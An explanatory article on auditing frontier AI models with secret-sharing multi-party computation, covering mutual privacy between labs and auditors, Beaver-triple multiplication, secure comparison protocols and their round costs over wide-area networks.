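# Auditing frontier AI models by secret-sharing computation over wide-area networks

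## What is a private audit, and how can two parties compute on secrets?

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that lets two or more parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning only the output they agreed on. Cryptographers have worked on MPC since the 1980s, and in the past few years many have applied it to neural networks, where one party supplies a model, another supplies an input, and neither sees what the other supplied. One possible use is auditing frontier AI models, the most capable systems of companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An outside auditor would put its own test questions to a company's model without the company (the lab) ever seeing the questions or the auditor ever seeing the numbers that make up the model. The main obstacle is time, because MPC based on secret sharing requires the two sides to exchange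 messages many times during a single run of the model, and each exchange between distant sites takes tens of milliseconds.

### The mutual privacy problem

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs increasingly use external evaluations to show that a model is safe enough to release, but often restrict evaluators to black-box access, which lets them send queries and read the outputs but not inspect the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says most current third-party evaluations use this kind of access, usually through an interface on the lab's own servers (an API). This protects the model well but does not protect the test questions, which arrive on the lab's servers as plain text.

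Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) formally define this conflict in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Each side has a private set, the information it wants to keep from the other, and a required set, the information it needs from the other for the evaluation to work. A privacy problem exists when one side's required set overlaps with the other side's private set. The problem is mutual when the overlap exists in both directions. They define information broadly, including assurances about what the other side is doing.

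The lab's private information starts with the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Training the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. Labs also hide the architecture (the number, type and size of a model's layers), because a better design gets more performance out of the same hardware. They hide the details of their safeguards too, because anyone who knows how a safeguard works can get round it more easily.

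The auditor's private set holds the test questions, the method and the metrics. If the questions leak into training data, a later model can score well because it has seen them, and the test no longer measures how it handles unfamiliar problems. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous themselves. The argument for hiding the method is that people who know exactly how they will be measured can raise their score without improving anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker's software recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. They point out that a lab would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

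A contract may not solve this. Some labs offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify it, and it is unclear whether labs extend it to external evaluations. As a precaution, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) add in *Double Blind Evals* that questions could accidentally enter a later training run even with contracts and no-logging systems in place. They cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. The lab could instead give the auditor a copy of the weights, but Trask and colleagues, whose team includes Google staff, know of no case in which an external evaluator received unencrypted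 frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

An auditor running a question-and-answer test needs the model's answers but does not need to see its weights. Bucknall and colleagues concede that the lab has no explicit need to read the questions either. It wants assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed bounds, and reading the questions is the easy way to get it. A computation on hidden inputs could therefore help with such a test. It offers much less when the auditor has to read the hidden data itself, for instance to search a training dataset for harmful material nobody has thought to look for.

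The lab and the auditor could also give their secrets to a neutral intermediary they both trust, if the lab were willing to give up that much control. Or they could use a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides its data even from the machine's operator. MPC requires neither a trusted intermediary that sees everything nor trust in a chip manufacturer.

MPC applied to a model is called secure or private inference. In *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) define it as inference in which the party with the model learns nothing about the input, and the party with the input learns nothing about the model except what the output reveals. An auditor who receives the model's probabilities for each possible next word, and not just its text, can work out some of the model's dimensions from them, even if the computation itself is secret.

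The protocols also don't hide everything that labs want to hide. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems for secure inference. Forty-nine protect both the input and the model's weights, but the architecture, matrix sizes and text length usually stay visible. A lab that regards its architecture as a trade secret would have to reveal part of it or disguise it by padding the model with dummy computation.

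### What the model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers that all have the same structure. Nearly all current language models use this design, called the transformer. BERT-Base, a small model that secure-inference researchers often use for tests, has 110 million weights and 12 layers. Large models have several times as many layers and far more weights in each.

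Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, lets every token use information from the others. The layer multiplies the vectors by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token, then multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant each token is to every other. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and these fractions determine how much of each token's value goes into the result. The second part, the feed-forward network, multiplies each vector by a weight matrix, applies a function called GELU to every number, and multiplies by a second matrix. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Normalisation steps around both parts rescale each vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

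The operations in secure inference fall into two groups. Matrix products use only additions and multiplications, while the nonlinear layers (softmax, GELU and normalisation) need exponentials, divisions, square roots or comparisons. On an ordinary computer, matrix products account for most of the computation. Das and colleagues describe how cryptography reverses this, making the nonlinear layers the more demanding part.

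A model that only classifies text, such as BERT-Base, finishes after one pass through its layers. A model that writes text produces one token per pass, appends it to the text, and starts again from the first layer. Each of these passes is called a decoding step. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies decoding as the source of a difficulty that single-pass models do not have, because each new token requires another pass through all the layers and therefore more communication over the network. The model can process the question in one pass, however long it is, because all its tokens exist at the start, but it must finish each token of the answer before it can begin the next.

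### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces, one for each party, that reveal the number only when combined. In the additive version, the pieces sum to the secret, and all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at twelve. Practical systems usually wrap at 2^64 because ordinary processors already do this when a 64-bit sum overflows. Examples are easier to follow modulo 256, where 255 + 1 = 0.

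*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) shares the number 5 in this way. The first share is a random number, 201. The second is 5 − 201 = −196, which wraps around to 60. Adding the shares gives 261, which wraps around to 261 − 256 = 5. Either share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first is random, and the second is the secret shifted by a random amount, so it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255 whatever the secret was.

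Suppose the 5 comes from an encoded test question. The auditor keeps 60 and sends 201 to the lab. The lab splits each of its weights in the same way, keeping one share and sending the other to the auditor. From then on, both sides hold a share of every value, but neither has the other's values in plain form.

Adding two shared numbers takes no communication, because each party adds its own two shares and the results are valid shares of the sum. Multiplying by a number that both parties know works the same way. To compute 3 × 5 + 2, the first party works out 3 × 201 + 2, which wraps to 93, and the second works out 3 × 60 = 180. These add up to 273, which wraps to 17. Only one party adds the 2, since otherwise it would be counted twice.

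Model weights are not whole numbers, so systems scale them up first. Pentyala and colleagues reserve 16 binary digits for the fraction, so they store 1.5 as 1.5 × 2^16 = 98,304. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, so −5 becomes 251 modulo 256. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scaling factor twice. Each party can remove the extra factor from its own share without communicating, but this introduces a tiny rounding error and a small chance of a larger one.

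Multiplying two *hidden* numbers is harder. If x is split into x₀ + x₁ and y into y₀ + y₁, their product contains the cross terms x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, and neither party holds both factors of either term. *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1991) introduced the usual solution, the Beaver triple. The parties do most of the work on random numbers in advance and correct the result afterwards. A triple consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab. Each party holds a share of each number but doesn't know any of the three.

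The parties use a and b as masks. They compute shares of d = x − a and e = y − b, send those shares to each other, and so both learn d and e in the clear. (Cryptographers call this opening a value.) Since x = d + a and y = e + b, the product is

xy = (d + a)(e + b) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Each party can now handle every term on the right by itself, because each term is a shared number, a shared number times a known one, or a known number.

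The example below shows the whole multiplication of x = 5, from the auditor's question, and y = 7, one of the lab's weights. The masks are small to keep the arithmetic short, but real masks come from the full range.

| Number | Value | Lab's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (question) | 5 | 201 | 60 |
| y (weight) | 7 | 100 | 163 |
| a (random) | 2 | 10 | 248 |
| b (random) | 3 | 20 | 239 |
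| c = ab | 6 | 50 | 212 |
| d = x − a | 3 | 191 | 68 |
| e = y − b | 4 | 80 | 180 |
| xy | 35 | 162 | 129 |

The lab subtracts its share of a from its share of x and gets 201 − 10 = 191. The auditor does the same and gets 60 − 248, which wraps to 68. For e, the lab gets 100 − 20 = 80 and the auditor gets 163 − 239, which wraps to 180. In the only communication, the lab sends 191 and 80, and the auditor sends 68 and 180. Both then add the pairs: 191 + 68 wraps to d = 3, and 80 + 180 wraps to e = 4. The lab computes 50 + 3 × 20 + 4 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 162, which includes the d·e term. The auditor omits that term and computes 212 + 3 × 239 + 4 × 248 = 1,921, which wraps to 129. The two results add up to 291, which wraps to 291 − 256 = 35.

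The lab saw that x − a is 3, but it does not know a, which could be any number, so x could be any number too. The same holds for the auditor and the weight. The protection fails if the parties reuse a mask on a different number, because two values of x under the same a would give two values of d that differ by as much as the secrets do. A large model therefore needs an enormous number of triples.

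The trick also works on whole matrices, with random matrices A and B and their product C in place of single numbers. One exchange then covers every multiplication in a matrix product, so Das and colleagues count it as a single online round. If the weights were public, the parties wouldn't need even that exchange, because each could multiply its shares by the known weights. The competition that Pentyala and colleagues entered worked this way, with only the candidate drug secret. An audit with mutual privacy needs the exchange because the weights are secret too.

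The offline phase produces the triples, needs no input data and can run days before the test. The online phase begins once the inputs are available. In many designs, a third party called the dealer generates the random material and never sees an input. Published running times often cover only the online phase, which can make a system look much faster than it is. For a batch of 512 predictions, Pentyala and colleagues measured about 5 seconds online, but their dealer needed 78 seconds to prepare.

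All of this assumes semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Das and colleagues count 55 of their 62 systems as making this assumption. Protecting against a party that sends false messages adds overhead, and an audit may well need that protection.

### Rounds, bytes and waiting

A round is one exchange of messages that has to finish before the next step can start. The number of rounds depends much more on which steps need the results of earlier ones than on how many steps there are. For example, finding the product of eight hidden numbers takes seven multiplications in any order. Doing them one after another takes seven rounds, because each multiplication needs the previous result. Multiplying the numbers in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two, takes only three rounds, because the multiplications at each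 stage don't depend on each other and the parties can put all their masked values for that stage in one message. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the number of rounds equals the computation's depth in multiplications, which is the length of the longest chain in which each multiplication needs the result of the one before.

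Measured counts also show that work done in parallel adds data but few rounds. When Pentyala and colleagues kept the protein and the weights secret as well as the drug, the number of comparisons per prediction rose about 34-fold, from 12,624 to roughly 435,000. The data sent by each party grew 82-fold, from 0.505 to 41.5 megabytes, while the number of rounds rose from 37 to 90.

The running time of a secure computation follows from these quantities:

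time ≈ rounds × RTT + bytes ÷ bandwidth + computation

Round-trip time (RTT) is the time it takes for a message to reach the other party and a reply to come back. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. The first two costs already appear in Beaver's 1991 abstract, where the aim is "as few rounds of communication and as small messages as possible".

Which of them slows the computation more depends on the network. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares secure inference on a local network (LAN) with a round-trip time (RTT) of 0.02 milliseconds and on wide-area networks (WANs), which connect distant sites, with an RTT of 70 milliseconds, 3,500 times as long. It treats the WAN as the realistic case because parties who must not collude will seldom keep their servers in one building under one operator. However, *CRYPTPEFT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates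 a WAN with a latency of only 4 milliseconds, so a "WAN result" means little unless the reader knows the delay.

The slowest of Huang and colleagues' WANs carries 70 megabytes per second, so it can move 4.9 megabytes during one RTT. A round that sends less than this spends more time waiting than sending. In the worked multiplication, each party sent two numbers, which take up 16 bytes at 64 bits each.

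A run is round-bound when it spends most of its time waiting for messages, and bandwidth-bound when it spends most of its time transferring data. *BlindStep* (2026), which describes a protocol for collaborative reasoning on private data, reports an extreme round-bound case. One variant of the protocol sent over 100 times as much data as another but finished sooner because it needed fewer rounds. It was 1.38 times as fast at a round-trip time (RTT) of 25 milliseconds and 1.74 times as fast at 100 milliseconds. The problem was small, and the other variant could be faster with much more data or a lower-bandwidth link.

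How long a round takes depends on whether the parties can send simultaneously. In the multiplication above, both parties send at the same time, so each waits only for the one-way delay, about half an RTT. If one party must receive a message before it can compute its reply, the other waits a full RTT.

Sources disagree on which of these to count. Under an older definition, quoted in *A Performance and Resource Consumption Assessment of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2018), every party computes, sends its messages and reads all those sent to it within one round, so a round amounts to a one-way delay. Pentyala and colleagues count at least one network latency per round, while Liu and colleagues count a full RTT. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) adds a round whenever the direction of communication switches. Many papers on secure inference do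 not report a complete count, so later work has to reconstruct one. For example, *EncFormer* (2026) gives rounds per layer for two rival systems, BOLT and BLB, based on analysis of their published protocols rather than measurement.

From here on, we assume that a round takes one full RTT unless stated otherwise. This conservative assumption overstates the waiting time by about a factor of two for a protocol that consists entirely of simultaneous openings.

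Batching sends a set of inputs through the model together, so that each message carries the masked values for all of them. The inputs share one set of rounds, but each still adds its own bytes, so batching reduces the network delay per input but not the amount of data. Pentyala and colleagues saw this on a link of one gigabit per second with a quarter of a millisecond of delay each way. As the batches grew, communication time fell to about 8.6 milliseconds per prediction and then stayed there, because almost all the remaining time was data transfer.

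Their protocol would behave differently over a long distance. On the WAN with a 70-millisecond round trip and 70 megabytes per second of bandwidth, a single prediction with its 37 rounds would spend 2.6 seconds waiting and 7 milliseconds moving data, which makes it round-bound. A batch of 1,000 would wait the same 2.6 seconds, but its 505 megabytes in each direction would take 7.2 seconds to send, which makes it bandwidth-bound. Sending would start to take longer than waiting at around 360 predictions, or half that if a round takes only a one-way delay.

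An audit of a model that writes text works the same way, except that the rounds repeat at every decoding step. All the questions in a batch share those rounds, so the waiting time is the number of rounds in one pass, times the number of tokens in the longest answer, times the RTT, however many questions the batch holds. The volume of data grows with every question and every token of every answer. If a pass took 1,000 rounds (a figure for illustration only) and the RTT were 70 milliseconds, each token would take 70 seconds, and a 100-token answer would take just under two hours. A batch of a thousand such answers would take the same time but require a thousand times as much data. The auditor might also have to pad short answers to a fixed length, because the lab can count the decoding steps, and every test would then take as long as its longest permitted answer.

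The actual number of rounds per pass depends mainly on the nonlinear layers. The parties can compute any product with a Beaver triple, but the usual form of softmax first requires finding the largest of a set of hidden scores, and neither party can tell from its own share which of two numbers is larger.

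## How many rounds does it take to compare two secret numbers?

To compare two hidden numbers, the parties subtract one from the other, which takes no communication, and test the sign of the result. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues), a system for running language models on secret-shared data, reduces every comparison to a sign test in this way, as earlier systems did. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, so the sign is the top bit. Modulo 256, the numbers from 0 to 127 have a top bit of 0, and those from 128 to 255, which stand for −128 to −1, have a top bit of 1.

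### Why neither party can see the sign

In the earlier example, the lab held 201 and the auditor held 60 as shares of the number 5. If the number had been −5, the lab could still have held 201 and the auditor 50, because 201 + 50 = 251, which represents −5. The lab sees the same share in both cases, and the auditor sees a random-looking number in both.

The difference lies in a carry. Without their top bits, the shares of 5 are 73 and 60, which add up to 133. This exceeds 127, so a 1 carries into the top position. The shares of −5 become 73 and 50, which add up to 123 and carry nothing. Gupta and colleagues use the general rule

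sign of x = (top bit of x₀) ⊕ (top bit of x₁) ⊕ (carry from the lower bits),

where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. For 5 the rule gives 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, and for −5 it gives 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1.

Each party knows its own top bit, so only the carry is missing, but the carry can depend on every lower bit of both shares. If the lab's share is 73, an auditor's share of 54 gives 127 and no carry, while 55 gives 128 and a carry, even though 54 and 55 differ only in their last bit.

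Finding the carry is also a comparison. The sum 73 + 60 reaches 128 exactly when 73 is greater than 127 − 60 = 67, and the lab knows the 73 while the auditor knows the 67. This is the millionaires' problem, which Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two rich people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Yao's millionaires learn the answer, but the lab and the auditor must keep it as another shared bit, because the signs of a model's internal values would reveal something about the question or the weights.

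The parties can use a Beaver triple to multiply two secret numbers in one exchange, but *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different* (2026) notes that comparison has no such direct formulation. To compare the numbers, the parties have to work on individual bits or prepare something more elaborate than a triple.

### Adding the shares in binary

One solution is to switch from arithmetic shares to binary ones, where each secret bit is the XOR of two random-looking bits. The parties can XOR hidden bits without communicating. The AND of two hidden bits is their product, so computing it takes a Beaver triple made of bits and one round of communication.

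The switch itself needs no messages. For each bit of the lab's arithmetic share, the lab keeps the bit as its binary share and the auditor takes 0. The auditor's arithmetic share is handled the same way, with the roles swapped. The parties now hold two binary numbers in shared form and have to add them without revealing them to each other.

Adding two numbers from right to left is slow because each carry depends on the one before. For 64-bit numbers, it would take about 64 rounds, or 4.5 seconds at a round-trip time (RTT) of 70 milliseconds.

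A parallel-prefix adder shortens this chain. At each position, the parties first work out whether the two bits *generate* a carry (both are 1) or would *propagate* one coming from the right (exactly one is 1). The generate bits take an AND, so they cost one round for all positions together, and the propagate bits take only an XOR. The parties then merge neighbouring positions into blocks. A block generates a carry if its upper half does, or if its lower half generates one and its upper half propagates it:

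G = G(upper) ⊕ P(upper) · G(lower)

P = P(upper) · P(lower)

The parties compute both products in the same round, and each round of merging doubles the block size, from 1 position to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. With the initial round and six rounds of merging, the sign test takes 7 rounds, or 0.49 seconds at 70 milliseconds per round. Cutting the numbers from 64 bits to 32 would save only one round.

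In *Practical and Secure Solutions for Integer Comparison*, Garay, Schoenmakers and Villegas apply the same idea directly to finding the larger of two numbers. The number with the larger upper half is larger. If the upper halves are equal, the lower halves determine the result, and the same rule applies when comparing each pair of halves. Their circuit uses about three multiplications per bit.

The comparison sends very little data. Balla (2025) describes *SecONNds*, a system for running image-recognition models on private data, and counts 4 bits of traffic per AND and fewer than 12 bits per bit of input for a comparison of this kind. Comparing 64-bit numbers therefore takes less than 96 bytes of traffic and uses about 185 bit triples prepared in advance. A link that carries 70 megabytes per second sends 96 bytes in under two microseconds, so practically all of the half-second is spent waiting.

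Balla's preferred protocol instead merges the bits one after another, which reduces the traffic by a third, to under 64 bytes, and needs fewer triples. On a local network with an RTT of 0.02 milliseconds, its 64 or so rounds take little more than a millisecond. With an RTT of 70 milliseconds, they take 4.5 seconds, and Balla suggests that developers switch between the two versions depending on the network. Protocols with a logarithmic number of rounds are still common in new work. For example, *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to set negative values to zero in computations with many parties.

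### Comparing in blocks with oblivious transfer

The parties can skip the lowest levels of the tree by comparing several bits at once. CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah, two systems for secure two-party inference, do this with oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers several messages and a receiver picks one. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the others.

Balla describes how both systems cut each number into blocks of 4 bits. A block has only 16 possible values, so the sender can write a table with one row for each value the receiver might hold. Each row records whether the sender's block is smaller and whether the blocks are equal, and the sender hides both answers with random bits. The receiver picks the row for its own block. The hidden answers it receives and the random bits the sender kept are binary shares of the two answers.

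A 64-bit number has 16 blocks, and the parties compare all of them in one round. They then merge the results in pairs, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes four more rounds. The five rounds take 0.35 seconds at an RTT of 70 milliseconds. If simultaneous messages take only half an RTT, the block method's advantage over the adder shrinks, with the block method taking 210 milliseconds and the adder 245. This is because the transfer still needs a full round trip, as the sender cannot reply until the receiver's request arrives.

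CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah follow the same steps, but by Balla's formulas, at the usual 128-bit security level, CrypTFlow2 sends about 590 bytes for a 64-bit comparison and Cheetah about 86. Most of the saving comes from silent oblivious transfer, which expands short random seeds into many random transfers with very little communication. The parties do this preparation themselves, so they don't need a dealer, but it takes a lot of computation.

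Larger blocks would save more rounds. Blocks of 8 bits would remove one level of merging, but each table would have 256 rows, and Cheetah's traffic would rise to about 526 bytes per comparison. The WAN described earlier moves 4.9 megabytes in 70 milliseconds, so at around 11,000 simultaneous comparisons, sending the extra 440 bytes for each would take as long as the saved round.

Balla also measured comparisons in a complete model, the small image-recognition network SqueezeNet. They took 61 to 76% of the running time in CrypTFlow2, Cheetah and a third system, HELiKs, but only 7 to 8% of the data in each. The runs were single-threaded, so the share of running time reflects computation on bits as well as waiting.

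### Protocols with a constant number of rounds

Theorists have long known how to compare secret numbers in a fixed number of rounds, regardless of their length. Damgård, Fitzi and colleagues (2006), in *Unconditionally Secure Constant-Rounds Multi-party Computation for Equality, Comparison, Bits and Exponentiation*, convert a shared number a into shares of its individual bits. The parties prepare shares of a random number r and of each of its bits, reveal a − r, and add this difference to the shared bits of r.

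A constant number of rounds can still be large. Nishide and Ohta, in *Multiparty Computation for Interval, Equality, and Comparison without Bit-Decomposition Protocol*, count 44 rounds and 205ℓ + 188ℓ·log₂ℓ multiplications for this comparison, where ℓ is the number of bits. Their own protocol takes 15 rounds and 279ℓ + 5 multiplications. At 64 bits, it reduces the number of multiplications from 85,312 to 17,861.

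Nishide and Ohta avoid the full conversion by using arithmetic modulo an odd prime p. Doubling a number below p/2 gives an even result, while doubling a number above p/2 wraps around and gives an odd one. With p = 11, for example, 3 becomes 6, but 7 becomes 14, which wraps to 3. The lowest bit of 2a therefore shows which half of the range a is in. To get a share of that bit, the parties add a random r to 2a, open the sum, and correct its lowest bit using the lowest bit of r and a test of whether the sum wrapped. They run this procedure on a, b and a − b in parallel, and the three results determine whether a is less than b.

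A sign test needs only one of the three, which takes 13 rounds and 5,953 multiplications. The method does not work in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic (modulo 2^64), because doubling a number there always gives an even result.

The large constants come from steps such as testing whether any of ℓ hidden bits is 1. A tree would need log₂ℓ rounds. A constant-round protocol adds up the bits and evaluates a polynomial of degree ℓ at the sum. The result is 0 if all the bits are 0 and 1 otherwise. The parties can compute all the powers in the polynomial at once, but they need separate random masks for each power.

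The tree is usually better at practical lengths. Garay and colleagues count 19 rounds, and 22 multiplications per bit, for the part of Damgård and colleagues' protocol that compares two numbers whose bits are already shared. They calculate that their own logarithmic circuit would be deeper only for numbers of at least 2^20 (about a million) bits.

Nishide and Ohta count only 8 rounds for the same step in the constant-round version, because they draw all the random values at the start. They estimate that a prefix circuit takes about 2 + log₂ℓ rounds, which is also 8 at 64 bits, and it uses 191 multiplications instead of 1,216. The parties could save two of the constant-round version's 8 rounds by drawing the random values offline, but this count covers only multiplications and leaves out the openings between them. Nishide and Ohta suggest prefix circuits for real implementations.

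Garay and colleagues also describe a two-party protocol that takes at most 9 rounds and protects against malicious parties. It works on encrypted bits and needs about 124 exponentiations per bit. These operations are slow, and one 64-bit comparison needs nearly 8,000 of them. Toft's *Sub-linear, Secure Comparison with Two Non-colluding Parties* (2011) presents a protocol whose number of multiplications grows more slowly than the length of the numbers being compared.

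More preparation can also make the tree shallower. Lin, Glani and Luo (2024), in *Low-Latency Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning Design via Secure MPC*, extend Beaver's method so that the parties can multiply n hidden numbers in one round. This requires shares of every possible product of the n masks, or 2^n − 1 prepared values instead of 3(n − 1). Four numbers need 15 values instead of 9, but ten need 1,023 instead of 27. An adder that merges four blocks at a time needs three rounds of merging for 64 bits instead of six, so the whole sign test would take four rounds. Lin and colleagues also stopped at four factors. On a transformer, their changes cut communication time by 20 to 25%, depending on the network, and increased the data sent by 16%.

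Recent constant-round protocols have much smaller constants. *Efficient Two-Online-Round Secure Comparison in the Plain Model* (Nuida and Ohata, 2026) presents a protocol that needs two online rounds and no trusted third party, so a comparison would take 0.14 seconds if each round took 70 milliseconds. For 64-bit numbers, the protocol sends about a quarter as many bits in total as a three-round protocol from 2025. It has a similar advantage over a two-round protocol from 2022 that was designed to use a trusted third party for its preparation. This result removes the main objection to constant-round comparison, at least for parties who can do the preparation in advance.

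### Opening a masked number and evaluating a key

Function secret sharing (FSS) reduces the online exchange to one opening. It splits a function into two keys, one for each party, and neither key alone reveals the function. Each party applies its key to the same public input and gets a share of the function's value at that input.

For example, suppose a dealer picks the random mask r = 100, and the parties open x + r. If x = 5, they both see 105, and the mask hides x. The dealer has also prepared a table with 256 entries, where entry 105 contains the sign of 105 − 100, entry 106 the sign of 106 − 100, and so on. Each party holds a binary share of every entry and looks up its share of entry 105. These two bits are shares of the sign of x.

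A table for 64-bit numbers would need 2^64 entries, so the dealer compresses it into a short key. Gupta and colleagues use the carry rule above to simplify what the key has to compute. The hidden number x is the sum of the opened value x + r, which both parties know, and −r, which neither knows. In the example these are 105 and 156. Their top bits are 0 and 1, and their lower parts, 105 and 28, add to 133 and produce a carry, so the sign is 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The dealer can prepare the top bit of −r in advance and share it directly. Only the carry needs a key, and the carry depends on whether a public number is smaller than a number the dealer knew in advance.

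Each party uses its key to work down a tree, starting with a random seed and expanding it level by level with a standard cipher (AES), following the bits of the public number. The keys encode one point, which depends on the mask. Once the public number's path leaves the path to that point, the two parties' expansions become identical and cancel out. The parties combine bits along the way to get shares of the result, which is whether the public number is below the encoded point.

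Each party sends 8 bytes to open a 64-bit value, then does the remaining work locally with 56 AES calls. The sign test therefore takes one round, or 70 milliseconds. But each party must already hold a single-use key, which is about 935 bytes by Gupta and colleagues' formula. In their system, a trusted dealer supplies the keys.

### The maximum of 128 numbers

Softmax usually starts by finding the largest attention score. The parties can do this with a knockout tournament. They compare 128 numbers in 64 pairs, then the 64 winners in 32 pairs, and so on until one number remains after 7 levels. All comparisons at a level share the same rounds.

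Each level must also pass on the larger number from each pair without revealing it. Nishide and Ohta write the larger of a and b as a + s·(b − a), where the hidden bit s is 1 when a is less than b. Multiplying by s takes one more round if the dealer has prepared a mask in both binary and arithmetic form. With a prefix adder, each level takes 8 rounds, 7 for the comparison and 1 for the multiplication. Finding the maximum takes seven levels, or 56 rounds, which is 3.9 seconds at 70 milliseconds per round. The 127 comparisons and selections transfer only about 14 kilobytes.

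Gupta and colleagues find the maximum of k numbers in 2⌈log₂k⌉ rounds, because each level takes one round to open the comparison result and another to open the masked winner. For 128 numbers, that is 14 rounds, or just under one second.

The table compares the methods at an RTT of 70 milliseconds. The data figures count traffic in both directions. For the two protocols that use arithmetic modulo a prime, these figures are based on 64-bit numbers and 32 bytes per multiplication, as with Beaver triples, and include traffic from work that the parties could move offline. The last column adds one round of selection per level, except for FSS.

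| Method | Rounds for one 64-bit comparison | Waiting | Data | Waiting for the maximum of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits merged one by one (Balla) | about 64 | 4.5 s | under 64 bytes | 32 s |
| Prefix adder | 7 | 0.49 s | under 96 bytes | 3.9 s |
| 4-bit blocks (Cheetah) | 5 | 0.35 s | 86 bytes | 2.9 s |
| Damgård and colleagues | 44 | 3.1 s | 2.7 MB | 22 s |
| Nishide and Ohta | 15 | 1.1 s | 0.57 MB | 7.8 s |
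| Nuida and Ohata | 2 | 0.14 s | – | 1.5 s |
| FSS (Gupta and colleagues) | 1 | 0.07 s | 16 bytes | 1.0 s |

Both prime-field protocols use seven of their rounds to prepare the random number r. Moving those rounds offline would leave Nishide and Ohta's protocol with eight rounds plus the openings, still more than the prefix adder needs.

The parties could also compare every pair of numbers instead of running a tournament. This takes 8,128 comparisons instead of 127, but the parties can do them all at once. With a prefix adder, the comparisons take 7 rounds, checking which number was larger in all its comparisons takes another 7, and selecting that number takes one. Finding the maximum then takes 15 rounds and about one second, roughly the same as FSS with a tournament.

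But the league sends at least 50 times as much data, which becomes a problem in a real model. GPT-2 runs attention in 12 parallel copies per layer, so with 128 tokens it needs 1,536 such maxima at once. The league would send about 1.2 gigabytes for these, which takes 17 seconds at 70 megabytes per second. The tournament would send about 22 megabytes, which takes a third of a second, in addition to its 3.9 seconds of waiting.

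### Dropping digits after a multiplication

The parties also use comparison in ordinary multiplication, when they truncate a product by dropping binary digits from the end to remove the extra scaling factor. If each party simply drops the digits from its own share, the result can be badly wrong.

The earlier multiplication of 5 by 7 gave shares of 162 and 129 for the product 35. To drop two binary digits, the parties have to divide by 4 and round down, which should give 8. But if each party does this to its own share, 162 becomes 40 and 129 becomes 32, which add up to 72. The original shares added up to 291 and wrapped around at 256, so the result is too large by 256 ÷ 4 = 64. The dropped digits can also produce a carry, which would make the result too small by 1. To truncate exactly, the parties have to detect both the wrap and the carry, and each requires a comparison between their shares.

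In local truncation, the parties avoid communicating by guessing that their shares wrap. The shares of a small positive number almost always do, so the parties subtract the correction without checking. For 64-bit shares of a number around 2^40, such as a product of size 256 with 32 fractional bits, the guess is wrong about once in 17 million truncations. A wrong guess causes an enormous error, and this will occasionally happen in a model that truncates millions of numbers per pass.

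Many systems for secure machine learning truncate locally, including the widely used CrypTen. Gupta and colleagues reject this method because recent work has established that it does not meet the standard definition of security for two-party computation. This matters for an audit because both sides would want a guarantee that covers the whole computation. A run with exact truncation can also match, digit for digit, the same fixed-point model run without secret sharing.

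Exact truncation with a prefix adder takes 8 rounds. The parties need 7 to find the wrap, and can find the small carry in those same rounds. They then use one more round to convert both bits back to arithmetic shares. At 70 milliseconds per round, this adds 0.56 seconds after every matrix product, regardless of the matrix's size.

Function secret sharing (FSS) reduces the communication needed to drop the low bits of a secret-shared number. If the parties know that a 64-bit value lies between −2^62 and 2^62, they can find the wrap from two top bits, and only the small carry needs a comparison. Gupta and colleagues' protocol then takes one round and 2 bits of communication per number. Without a known limit on the value, it takes three rounds, and dropping 12 bits requires 108 bits of communication per number.

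Cheetah ignores the small carry and accepts the resulting error of 1 in the last digit. Balla cites earlier work showing that neural networks tolerate this well. Cheetah also postpones truncation until after the step that sets negative values to zero. The parties then know that the number is not negative and can find the wrap with a single AND on their top bits. Together these changes reduced comparison time in Balla's SqueezeNet test from 140 seconds to about 60. The second change cannot be applied directly to transformers with GELU, because GELU lets small negative values through. These models have to truncate after each matrix product by one of the other methods, and the truncation can then take longer than the multiplication, which needs only one round.

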